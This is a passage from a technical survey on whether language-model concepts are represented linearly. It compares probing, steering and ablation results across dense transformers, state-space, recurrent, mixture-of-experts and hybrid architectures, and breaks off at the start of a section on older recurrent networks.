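# Linear concept representations in state-space, recurrent and mixture-of-experts language models

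## How the architectures work and where a concept direction can sit

A linear concept representation is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept a person could name, such as French text or a false statement. Researchers have found many of these directions in dense transformers, the standard design for large language models. A linear classifier can use the direction to detect the concept, and adding the direction to the model's internal activity as it runs pushes its output toward the concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models encode some concepts (the weak form) or all concepts (the strong form) linearly.

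Most of the evidence for linear concept representations comes from dense transformers, but many newer language models have a different design. Some replace most or all of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. Others split their feed-forward networks into many experts and run only a few for each token. Both changes create new places where a model could represent a concept, and a direction found in a dense transformer may not have a counterpart there.

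### The dense transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, it scores every entry in its vocabulary by how likely that entry is to come next. To compute these scores, the model looks up the token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers), and passes it through a stack of layers. Along the way, it computes numbers specific to the text, called activations, using weights, which are numbers fixed during training.

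A transformer keeps one vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. In the notation of Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, layer $\ell$ computes some function $F_\ell$ of the vector $h_\ell$ and adds the result:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Once every layer, including the last, has added its output, the model rescales the resulting vector $h_{\text{final}}$ and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, to get the vocabulary scores:

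$$\text{scores} = \text{Norm}(h_{\text{final}})\,W_U$$

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so a direction can carry information across many layers. The unembedding gives each vocabulary token its own direction in the residual stream, and the token's score is the dot product of that direction with the rescaled final vector. The last step of the model is therefore linear apart from the rescaling.

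Inside a layer, attention moves information between tokens. Linear maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of the current token's query with its own key and every earlier one, uses the softmax function to convert the results into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. To avoid recomputing old keys and values at every step, it stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token. After attention, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through all of the feed-forward network's parameters.

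Researchers look for concept directions in these vectors mainly by probing and averaging. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations. It learns a vector $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. The difference in means, which needs no training, is the average activation with the concept present minus the average with it absent, and it serves as the concept's direction. Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs, most often by adding a concept direction scaled by a multiplier that sets the strength and sign of the edit. Paulo and colleagues usually kept the multiplier between −3 and 3. They also introduced state steering, which applies the same edit to a recurrent model's memory.

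### Mamba and the selective state

A recurrent layer does attention's job of carrying information forward, but with a memory that never grows. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe the trade-off as one of compression: attention stores the whole context and pays for it in memory and time, while a recurrent model is cheap to run and only as good as its summary of the text. Their design, Mamba, is a state-space model, meaning a recurrent model whose new state is a linear function of its previous state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update and the readout of such a layer as

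$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, which the model computes from the residual stream, and $s_t$ is the recurrent state. $A_t$ controls how much of the previous state carries over, $B_t$ writes the new input into the state, and $C_t$ reads the state out into the output $y_t$. The term $D_t x_t$ lets the current input affect the output without going through the state.

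Earlier state-space models used the same coefficients at every token. Mamba is "selective": it computes $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ from the current input. The matrix $A$ itself stays fixed after training, but it enters the update as $\exp(\Delta A)$, so the step size controls how fast the memory fades. In the simplest case, with one state number per channel, Gu and Dao show that the update reduces to

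$$s_t = (1-g_t)\,s_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

where $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. When $g_t$ is near 0 the layer ignores the token and keeps its memory; when it is near 1 the layer overwrites the memory with the token.

In one test, the model had to copy certain tokens and skip the random lengths of filler between them. A selective layer reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for a layer with fixed coefficients in an otherwise identical Mamba block. Because the selective layer's coefficients depend on the input, its state is not a linear function of the whole text, although $s_t$ depends linearly on $s_{t-1}$ once the coefficients are known.

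In Mamba, the recurrence is one part of a larger block. The block projects the residual vector up to twice its width, then passes it through a short convolution over the most recent tokens and through the recurrence. It multiplies the result by a gate, projects it back down and adds it to the residual stream. The original Mamba stacks these blocks with no attention and no separate feed-forward networks.

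### Matrix states in RWKV and Gated DeltaNet

Another line of recurrent models arrived at much the same update from attention. If a model drops the softmax, it no longer needs to store every key and value separately and can add them all into one matrix. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, write this basic form, linear attention, as

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

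The outer product $v_t k_t^\top$ is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of the value times the $j$-th number of the key. Each token adds one such matrix to the state, and a later token reads the state by multiplying it with its own query. If the keys have length one and are all at right angles to each other, a query equal to an old key returns exactly the value stored with that key. If the keys overlap, the result also includes other values, each in proportion to its key's overlap with the query. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, so some keys must overlap once a text has more than $d$ tokens.

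Newer designs differ mainly in how they forget. Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, multiplies the old state by a single number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, separately for each head (one of several parallel copies of the mechanism), so all stored pairs in a head fade together. The delta rule, an older idea, instead removes part of the value held under the current key before it writes the new one. Gated DeltaNet combines them:

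$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The number $\beta_t$ sets how completely the new value replaces the old. Yang and colleagues tested 1.3-billion-parameter models by hiding a number in a text of about 4,000 tokens and asking the models to retrieve it. Mamba-2 succeeded 56.2% of the time and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. At 8,000 tokens, their success rates fell to 17.0% and 29.6%.

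RWKV, an open-source family of recurrent language models, developed similarly. Version 4 keeps a vector as its state, and version 5 keeps a matrix for each head. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the successive update rules. Version 5 decays the state at fixed rates, version 6 lets the rates depend on the input, and version 7 adds a generalised delta rule that can remove content stored under one key and write content under another. All the matrix versions still add the outer product of a value and a key to the state at each token. In RWKV-7, each head's matrix is 64 by 64.

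To probe a matrix state, one can flatten it into a vector, and a concept direction is then itself a matrix. Suppose a value $v$ stands for "French". Storing it under key $k$ adds the pattern $v k^\top$, and storing it under another key $k'$ adds $v k'^\top$. If the keys are orthogonal, so are the two patterns, and a probe for one can miss the other entirely, even though a query with the right key would recover "French" in both cases. As the model forgets, a stored pattern in Mamba-2 shrinks but keeps its direction within a head, because a single number scales the head's whole state. In the original Mamba, the state coordinates can fade at different rates, so a stored pattern can change direction as it shrinks.

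### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model leaves attention or recurrence as it is and changes the feed-forward networks. In place of one network, a layer has many, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The router is a linear map. As Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, write it, the scores for all the experts are $R^\top h$, where $h$ is the token's residual vector and $R$ a matrix with one column per expert. The model keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, turns the scores into weights $g_i$, and adds up the outputs of the chosen experts $E_i$:

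$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} g_i\, E_i(h)$$

It then adds $y$ to the residual stream. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, gives typical numbers. The model has 128 experts per layer, of which each token uses six, plus two shared experts that run for every token. Only 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters are active for each token.

The top-$k$ step is a sharp threshold, which a dense transformer does not have. A small change to $h$ usually leaves the selection unchanged and alters the output smoothly, but if two experts have nearly equal scores, it can swap one for the other. Steering a mixture-of-experts model by adding a direction may therefore also change which weights process the token, to the extent that the direction lies in the part of the residual stream that the router reads. The selection itself can also carry information, since there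 are about 5.4 billion ways to pick six experts out of 128. An expert path, the sequence of top-scoring experts that a token visits across layers, is a coarser record of the same choices.

### Hybrid models

A hybrid model combines attention layers with recurrent layers, usually to get most of the speed of recurrence while keeping attention's exact lookup of earlier tokens. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the layers run in sequence. Each block adds the output of a "mixer" to the residual stream, and then adds the output of a feed-forward network. The mixer is full attention in some blocks and recurrence in the others. Qwen3.5, from Alibaba, repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Nemotron 3 uses attention more sparingly. Most of its stack alternates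 Mamba-2 layers with expert layers, with only a few attention layers among them (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025).

Falcon-H1 instead runs the two mechanisms in parallel. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compares small models of both kinds. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, 18 of them recurrent and 6 attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each with a Mamba-2 path and an attention path that process the same input. In Qwen3.5, probing the residual stream before and after an attention layer can show what attention contributed. In Falcon-H1, both paths contribute within the same block, so separating their contributions requires a measurement inside the block.

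### Current use of these designs

Several of the largest open-weight models of 2026 are both hybrid and mixture-of-experts. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of 896 experts (Kimi, 2026). Its model card lists 104 billion active parameters and 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent mechanism closely related to Gated DeltaNet, and 24 use attention. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the successor K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on November 4, 2026, keeps the 69 recurrent layers and changes only the type of attention in the other 24.

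Other developers have built similar models. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters with 18 billion active, according to its documentation. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* counts 34 recurrent layers and 11 attention layers in the model. NVIDIA's largest model of this type has 550 billion parameters with 55 billion active, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* also lists IBM's Granite 4 and Olmo Hybrid as hybrids.

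DeepSeek-V4 belongs in a different group because it is a mixture-of-experts transformer with no recurrent layers. The "hybrid attention" in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines two compressed forms of attention. Experts are the more common of the two changes. When Ye and colleagues wrote their paper, all ten of the top-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the comparison site Artificial Analysis were mixture-of-experts models.

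### The places where a concept could be stored

Across these designs there are five main candidates.

| Place | Models that have it | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | All the modern designs above | One token at one layer | The model's width |
| Recurrent state | Mamba, RWKV, Gated DeltaNet, hybrids | The text so far, compressed | Fixed |
| KV cache | Transformers, hybrids | The tokens so far, one entry each | Grows with the text |
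| Expert outputs | Mixture-of-experts models | One token, before the outputs join the residual stream | One vector per chosen expert |
| Choice of experts | Mixture-of-experts models | One token, as a discrete selection | A few expert labels per layer |

A recurrent layer fills its state from the residual stream, and the state can affect the output only when a layer reads it back into the residual stream. The same holds for the KV cache. A concept can therefore be absent from the residual stream at one token but present in the state or the cache, and reappear in the residual stream several tokens later. A probe on the residual stream alone would miss it in between.

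The memories are also much larger than the residual stream. Wang and Reid list the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Mamba as having 64 blocks and a residual stream of 2,560 numbers. Each block doubles the width to 5,120 channels, and each channel has $N$ state numbers, so the state is $2N$ times as large as the residual vector. With $N = 16$, the default in the released code, a block's state holds 81,920 numbers, or 32 times the residual width. Newer models have even larger states relative to the residual stream. *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives a configuration of 64 heads with a state of 64 × 128 each, or 524,288 numbers per Mamba-2 layer, which is roughly 195 times the model's width of 2,688.

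A transformer's KV cache soon grows larger than even Mamba's combined states. Pythia-2.8B, a transformer with 32 layers and the same width as Mamba 2.8B, stores a key and a value of 2,560 numbers each in every layer, or 163,840 numbers per token. Mamba's 64 states together hold about 5.2 million numbers, and Pythia's cache reaches that size after 32 tokens.

When a linear classifier has more coordinates than training examples, it can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A few thousand examples somewhat constrain a probe on the residual stream's 2,560 numbers, but not a probe on the flattened state's 81,920. Perfect training accuracy on a flattened state is therefore very weak evidence that the state encodes the concept, and held-out examples and controls matter more there than in the residual stream.

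### The shared residual stream and its exceptions

Mamba, RWKV, hybrid and mixture-of-experts models keep two parts of the transformer's structure, a residual stream that each layer adds to and a linear unembedding at the end. Methods that rely only on these parts should carry over without modification. Paulo and colleagues made this argument for the tuned lens, which translates the residual stream at each layer into next-token predictions.

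A classical one-layer recurrent network computes $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$ and applies a linear output map, the unembedding, to $h_t$. It has no residual stream. The vector $h_t$ is both the memory and the input to the unembedding, and at every token the tanh function keeps each of its entries between -1 and 1. If such a network represents a concept as a direction, an additive residual stream cannot be the reason.

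Some of the newest models have begun to alter the residual stream itself. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four, and let each layer mix them:

$$x_{\ell+1} = H^{\text{res}} x_\ell + (H^{\text{post}})^\top F(H^{\text{pre}} x_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ stands for all the streams together, $H^{\text{pre}}$ combines them into one input for the layer, $H^{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes them. In a 27-billion-parameter model with unconstrained mixing, the worst-case amplification across layers peaked at about 3,000, where 1 means no amplification. Xie and colleagues therefore require the entries of $H^{\text{res}}$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. Mixing then leaves the average of the streams unchanged, so a direction that a layer writes into the average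 persists much as it would in an ordinary residual stream, but differences between the streams can fade. DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3-Flash use this scheme, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a modified version, also with four streams.

Kimi K3 instead uses attention residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $l$ as a weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs, $a_l = \sum_i \alpha_{l,i} v_i$. The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax, whereas an ordinary residual stream weights every earlier output equally. The model computes each weight from the output that the weight multiplies. Adding a concept direction to one layer's output would therefore change both that output and its weight in the input to later layers, so the effect of steering need not be proportional to the size of the edit, even before the next layer processes its input.

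## What it means for a concept to be represented linearly

Researchers who report that a model represents a concept linearly may be making any of four claims, and each claim needs its own test and control.

| Claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is readable: a linear probe can detect it | Accuracy on held-out examples | The same probe trained on shuffled labels |
| The concept is steerable: editing along the direction changes the output as intended | Add the direction while the model runs | Random directions of equal length |
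| The model uses the direction in its own computation | Remove the information and measure how well the model does its task | A newly trained probe on the edited activations, and random deletions of equal size |
| The model encodes all its concepts this way | Test many concepts | Held-out concepts, which played no part in developing the method |

Readability, steerability and use are properties of a single concept in a single model. Evidence for any of them supports some version of the weak linear representation hypothesis, which holds that some concepts are represented linearly, while the strong form holds that all are. Smith drew this distinction in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), and considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative.

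Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the weak form is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a nonlinear concept was not one of the "some". They propose that every claim should specify the model, the place in the model, the concept and the dataset, and whether it concerns how a representation forms or how it is used. The result can depend on exactly how the concept is defined. In a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but linear probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%.

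### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a model's activations had only two numbers. Four French texts give (9, 7), (3, 1), (7, 3) and (5, 5), and four English texts give (5, 7), (−1, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5). The French mean is (6, 4) and the English mean is (2, 4), so the difference in means is

$$d = (6,4) - (2,4) = (4,0)$$

To classify a text, one can take the dot product of $d$ with its activation $h$ and subtract the dot product of $d$ with the midpoint between the means, (4, 4), which gives a score of $4h_1 - 16$. A new text at (6, 3) scores 8 and counts as French, while the English text at (1, 5) scores −12.

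Steering adds $d$ to an activation, which moves the English text from (1, 5) to (5, 5), where it scores 4 and coincides with one of the French texts. If later layers use the first number to set the output language, the model will write French. If they don't use that number, the output stays English even though the classifier's answer changes.

This classifier gets two of the eight texts wrong, (3, 1) and (5, 7). Within each language the two numbers tend to rise and fall together, so the second number helps to interpret the first even though its average is the same in both languages. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this with the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$:

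$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1} d, \qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \propto (5,-4)$$

The score $5h_1 - 4h_2$ with a threshold of 4 classifies all eight texts correctly, but $w$ is a worse steering direction than $d$. Scaled to the same length as $d$, $w$ is about (3.1, −2.5), so adding it moves the first number only 78% as far and also changes the second. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) makes the general point that a probe vector is a rule for scoring activations, and adding it to an activation uses it as a different kind of object.

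In real models too, the direction that best detects a concept is not always the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range of directions between a covariance-adjusted probe and the difference in means in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, the last of which belongs to a hybrid family. It compared directions at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally. The best probes scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, a near-optimal probe direction steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means.

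### Readable concepts that resist steering

Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how much accuracy it can reach without the concept. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained probes to read parity, which is whether a sequence of zeros and ones so far contains an odd number of ones. Probes trained on labels from the wrong sequences stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. A gap like this establishes that the information is present in linear form, but not whether an edit along the probe's direction would change anything.

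In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction that detected a concept but did not steer the model as intended. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real and invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a linear probe and the difference in means each separated the two groups perfectly. But adding the difference in means made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. That direction was nearly perpendicular to one that promoted refusal words.

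For answer format, by contrast, a single direction taken from the unembedding both detected whether the model would wrap its output in code markers and, when added at layers 20–25, removed the markers from every answer. None of 100 random directions of equal length did so.

### Steering without evidence of use

Random directions are an important control because any large enough edit changes a model's output. Matching them to the concept direction on side effects is stricter than matching on length, since two directions of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker used this stricter control when they steered three models toward answering "I don't know". On questions where the models gave unstable wrong answers, steering raised the rate of that answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect on neutral text raised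 it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

Even if editing a direction has a specific effect, the model may not normally use that direction. Jiang cites a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the output as if a concept had changed, but acted through an otherwise dormant pathway.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering directions with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Across 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching feature appeared among the top 20 components of the steering direction at most 0.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence than Makelov's, because the autoencoder may have split the concept differently or missed it.

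### Testing use in transformers and Mamba

The usual way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to delete the probe's direction and see whether the model gets worse at its task. But a model can store the same information along several directions. Jiang gives the example of an activation $h = (y, y)$, which stores a value $y$ twice. If a probe reads the first copy, deleting its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second copy without loss. The model's performance collapses if later layers read the first copy and does not change if they read the second. In both cases $y$ is still available in the layer, so the result cannot show whether the model needed it.

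To see how often this happens, Jiang compared architectures on three tasks that require a model to track a state: parity, the running product of permutations of three objects, and the number of currently open brackets. The main models had four layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers, and included a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, with residual connections added. Jiang trained each model on 50,000 sequences of 40 tokens per task, with four random seeds, and always probed and edited the residual stream after a block.

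Deleting a single direction removed almost no information. In Mamba's last layer, a probe decoded parity with 98.7% accuracy before the deletion, and a new probe decoded it with 98.8% accuracy afterward. In the transformer's first layer, probes decoded the number of open brackets perfectly before and after.

Jiang therefore deleted one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no probe beat chance or 100 directions were gone. Jiang then ran the model without those directions and compared the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. The table gives the share of above-chance task accuracy that each model lost. On the brackets task, deleting 100 random directions also damaged the model, so the table gives the results for deleting 32.

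| Model | Parity, probe directions | Parity, random directions | Brackets, 32 probe directions | Brackets, 32 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5% | 0.1% | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Mamba | 46.4% | 0.0% | 56.4% | 3.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 1.0% |
| LSTM | 96.5% | 0.0% | 57.1% | 28.1% |
| GRU | 77.9% | 2.4% | 72.6% | 14.0% |

These losses are good evidence that both transformers and state-space models depend on linearly readable information for these tasks. Mamba's low figure on parity has a standard deviation of 40 points across seeds. In one run, deleting 23 directions reduced new probes to chance, but the model still solved the task. In that run, the variable was readable at that layer, but the model did not need its linear form there.

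Jiang also fine-tuned two small pretrained models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. On parity, deleting up to 256 of their 768 dimensions removed 71% of Pythia's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba's, while random deletions removed under 3%. Most of the targeted deletions left some linear information behind, so removing all of it might lower accuracy further.

In the pretrained models, the best layer for probing was also not always the layer where an edit did the most damage. For brackets, probes were most accurate in the last layer of both models, at 98.8% in Pythia and 99.0% in Mamba. Deleting the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier, where it removed 30% of Pythia's above-chance accuracy and 46% of Mamba's. In Mamba's last layer, the same deletion removed only 0.7%. The peak losses varied by about 20 points across seeds, and deleting a single direction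 measures how fragile a layer is, not whether the model needs the information. Still, the comparison shows that probe accuracy identifies the layers where information is linearly available, which are not always the layers where the computation depends on it.

Refitting a probe after a deletion also affects how to interpret negative results. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's predictions of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true values, but deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random earlier token. The attention result shows that these models find the answer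 by attending to the matching bracket. To conclude from the deletion that they can do without depth, we need to know that a new probe fitted afterwards can no longer find it. Sharma and colleagues' edits to the queries and keys suggest that attention does use depth and distance.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

A model can represent some concepts as linear directions and still violate the strong form. According to Lee and colleagues, GPT2-small represents the sentiment of film reviews as a single direction but the days of the week as a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles by grouping related sparse-autoencoder features. They then moved a model's activations along a circle while it did modular addition, which wraps around as the days do at the end of the week, and the output changed as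 predicted.

An idealised version places day $k$, counting Monday as 0, at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Seven linear scores, each the dot product of the activation with one day's position, can identify the day by which score is largest. No single direction can put the days in order, because Sunday lies next to Monday. Additive steering also fails to generalise, because moving every day forward by one requires a rotation. For example, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78), and adding it to Thursday gives a point whose highest score is still Thursday's.

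The circle refutes the strong form if linear means one direction per concept, but it is a two-dimensional linear feature if linear also covers small subspaces. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports codes based on magnitude in small recurrent networks, and even the broader definition does not cover these. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng) distinguishes storing concepts as a sum of directions from recovering each one with a linear probe. A layer can store concepts this way even if a linear probe cannot recover each one, since recovery may need a nonlinear method when many directions overlap.

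The results of testing the strong form depend on which concepts are sampled. Lee and colleagues report that researchers studying GPT-J and OLMo, models with 6 and 7 billion parameters, found linear maps for relations whose members often appear together in the training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and CEO. Testing only familiar concepts would therefore overstate how common linearity is. Jiang's study shows a similar risk in the choice of tasks. A pattern in layer-by-layer probe accuracy held across the three original tasks, but none of the three predictions Jiang fixed in advance for new tasks held in both the transformer and Mamba.

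### What would count as a failure to replicate

Before concluding that a new architecture lacks a direction for a concept, researchers need evidence that the model has the concept at all. It should perform a task that requires the concept about as well as the transformer it is compared with. In an early comparison of 1.4-billion-parameter models, Jiang found that probes for the type of the innermost open bracket were near chance in one Pythia run but reached 81% in Mamba. Once the models had similar task accuracy, the probes reached 84–87% in both.

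If a model performs comparably to a transformer, readability fails to replicate when linear probes do no better than shuffled-label controls anywhere the model could plausibly represent the concept, including the recurrent state, while the same method succeeds in the transformer. If a nonlinear probe then succeeds, the model probably encodes the concept nonlinearly. Steering fails to replicate if directions built in several ways, and tested at several layers and strengths, do no better than random directions with the same side effects. The finding that a model uses the linear representation fails to replicate if erasing it leaves newly trained probes at chance but does not reduce the model's performance.

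The probe and the edit must also act on the same vector. Mamba's code returns a block's output and the residual stream separately, before adding them, so it is easy to probe one and edit the other. Because of this mismatch, an earlier analysis found no layer of pretrained Mamba that was sensitive to the deletion. After correcting it, Jiang found the 46% loss.

A weak steering effect alone does not show that the direction is absent. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that, for a small edit $v$ to an activation $h$, the change in the probability of words that express a concept is approximately a product of three factors:

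$$\text{effect} \approx \sigma_p(J_h v)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c,\,J_h v)$$

The matrix $J_h$ converts a small change in the activation into changes in the vocabulary scores, and $r_c$ is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities $p$. Capacity, $\sigma_p(J_h v)$, measures how much the edit moves the scores. Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r_c)$, is small when the concept's words have almost no probability or already have nearly all of it. Alignment, the correlation, measures whether the edit favours the concept's words over others.

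Across four transformers and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. Steering toward French may therefore do little in the middle of a Python function, where French words have almost no probability, even if a probe detects the language perfectly. The result also depends on which behaviour researchers measure, since an edit can change which concept a model names without changing how the model reasons with it.

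The choice of layers can also hide an effect. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the edit took effect but faded within a few layers, and steering across a range of layers did change the output. Steering strength also needs to be chosen carefully. Sadeghi and Becker set it relative to the length of the activation, but still used a tenth as much in Gemma as in Llama and Qwen. Using a transformer's layer and strength settings on Mamba without adjusting them could produce a null result even if both models encode the concept linearly.

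## Linear and non-linear codes in older recurrent networks

Recurrent networks provided some of the earliest evidence for linear concept representations. Two of the three results below predate the transformer, which appeared in June 2017. Later, they provided a clear counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis.

### Word vectors from a recurrent language model

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported the first of these results in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). They took a recurrent network trained to predict the next word and examined its input weights, which assign one vector to each word in the vocabulary. Pairs of words with the same relation differed by roughly the same vector, so that

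$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}$$

To test this, they asked questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", computed $b - a + c$, and picked the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result. For grammatical relations, such as "good" to "better", this method gave the right answer almost 40% of the time. Guessing would almost never succeed, since any word in the vocabulary could be the answer.

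The pattern proved less general in later tests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind but below 30% on a larger benchmark. The offsets are also between input vectors, which the network looks up before any recurrent computation. They are evidence that next-word prediction can produce linear structure, but not that the recurrent state has any.

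### A sentiment unit in an LSTM

The LSTM, for years the most widely used recurrent network, carries two vectors from token to token, a memory cell and a hidden state. It computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1, from its input and its previous hidden state. The gates control how much of each entry in the cell the network keeps, overwrites and outputs.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text. They then trained linear classifiers on the final state of the memory cell for several labelled datasets, and noticed that one unit corresponded to sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

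A single unit is a direction whose vector has only one non-zero entry. The LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which may make the network more likely to keep a concept in one unit. The training text probably helped too, because the sentiment of a product review predicts a great deal about its wording.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value at every step while the network generated text. The network produced positive reviews with the unit at 1 and negative ones with it at −1, although some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. This is an early example of state steering, since the edit acts on the network's memory. The evidence for steering is weaker than the evidence that sentiment can be read from the unit, because Radford and colleagues printed random samples instead of scoring a large set of outputs and did not report what happens when other units are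 fixed.

### Editing an LSTM's memory of a subject

An English verb in the present tense must match its subject in number, as in "the dog chases" and "the dogs chase". A language model therefore has to retain the subject's number until the verb, even if nouns of the opposite number come in between. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to read this number from a two-layer LSTM language model with 650 units per layer. In the second layer's hidden state, the probes averaged 90% accuracy on sentences where the model then gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and 62% on sentences where it gave the wrong form the higher probability.

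They also trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. The probe trained at the subject worked poorly on later words, while probes trained on the words between the subject and verb worked well at each other's positions. The LSTM therefore seems to represent the same concept in at least two ways, one at the subject and another between the subject and the verb. A direction found at one token can fail to identify the concept at another, even if the concept is linear at both.

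To test whether the model uses the information, Giulianelli and colleagues stopped it just after the subject and adjusted both its hidden state and its memory cell so that the probe's prediction moved closer to the correct answer. If the probe is a logistic regression with weights $w$, the adjustment to a state $h$ is

$$h' = h - \eta\,(p - y)\,w$$

where $p$ is the probe's probability that the subject is plural, $y$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and $\eta$ was 0.5. The edit is then a form of steering along the probe's direction, and it is stronger when the probe is more wrong. The model read the rest of the sentence normally.

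The edit raised the model's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, a gain of three sentences out of only 41. On variants with random content words, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a gain of about 18 out of 369. Probes at later words also became more accurate, including probes on gates that the edit had not touched, so the network carried the change forward. Because the method needs the correct answer, the gain measures the direction's influence, not an improvement in the model's own ability. The experiment did not include a comparison with random directions.

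### A network that has to repeat a sequence

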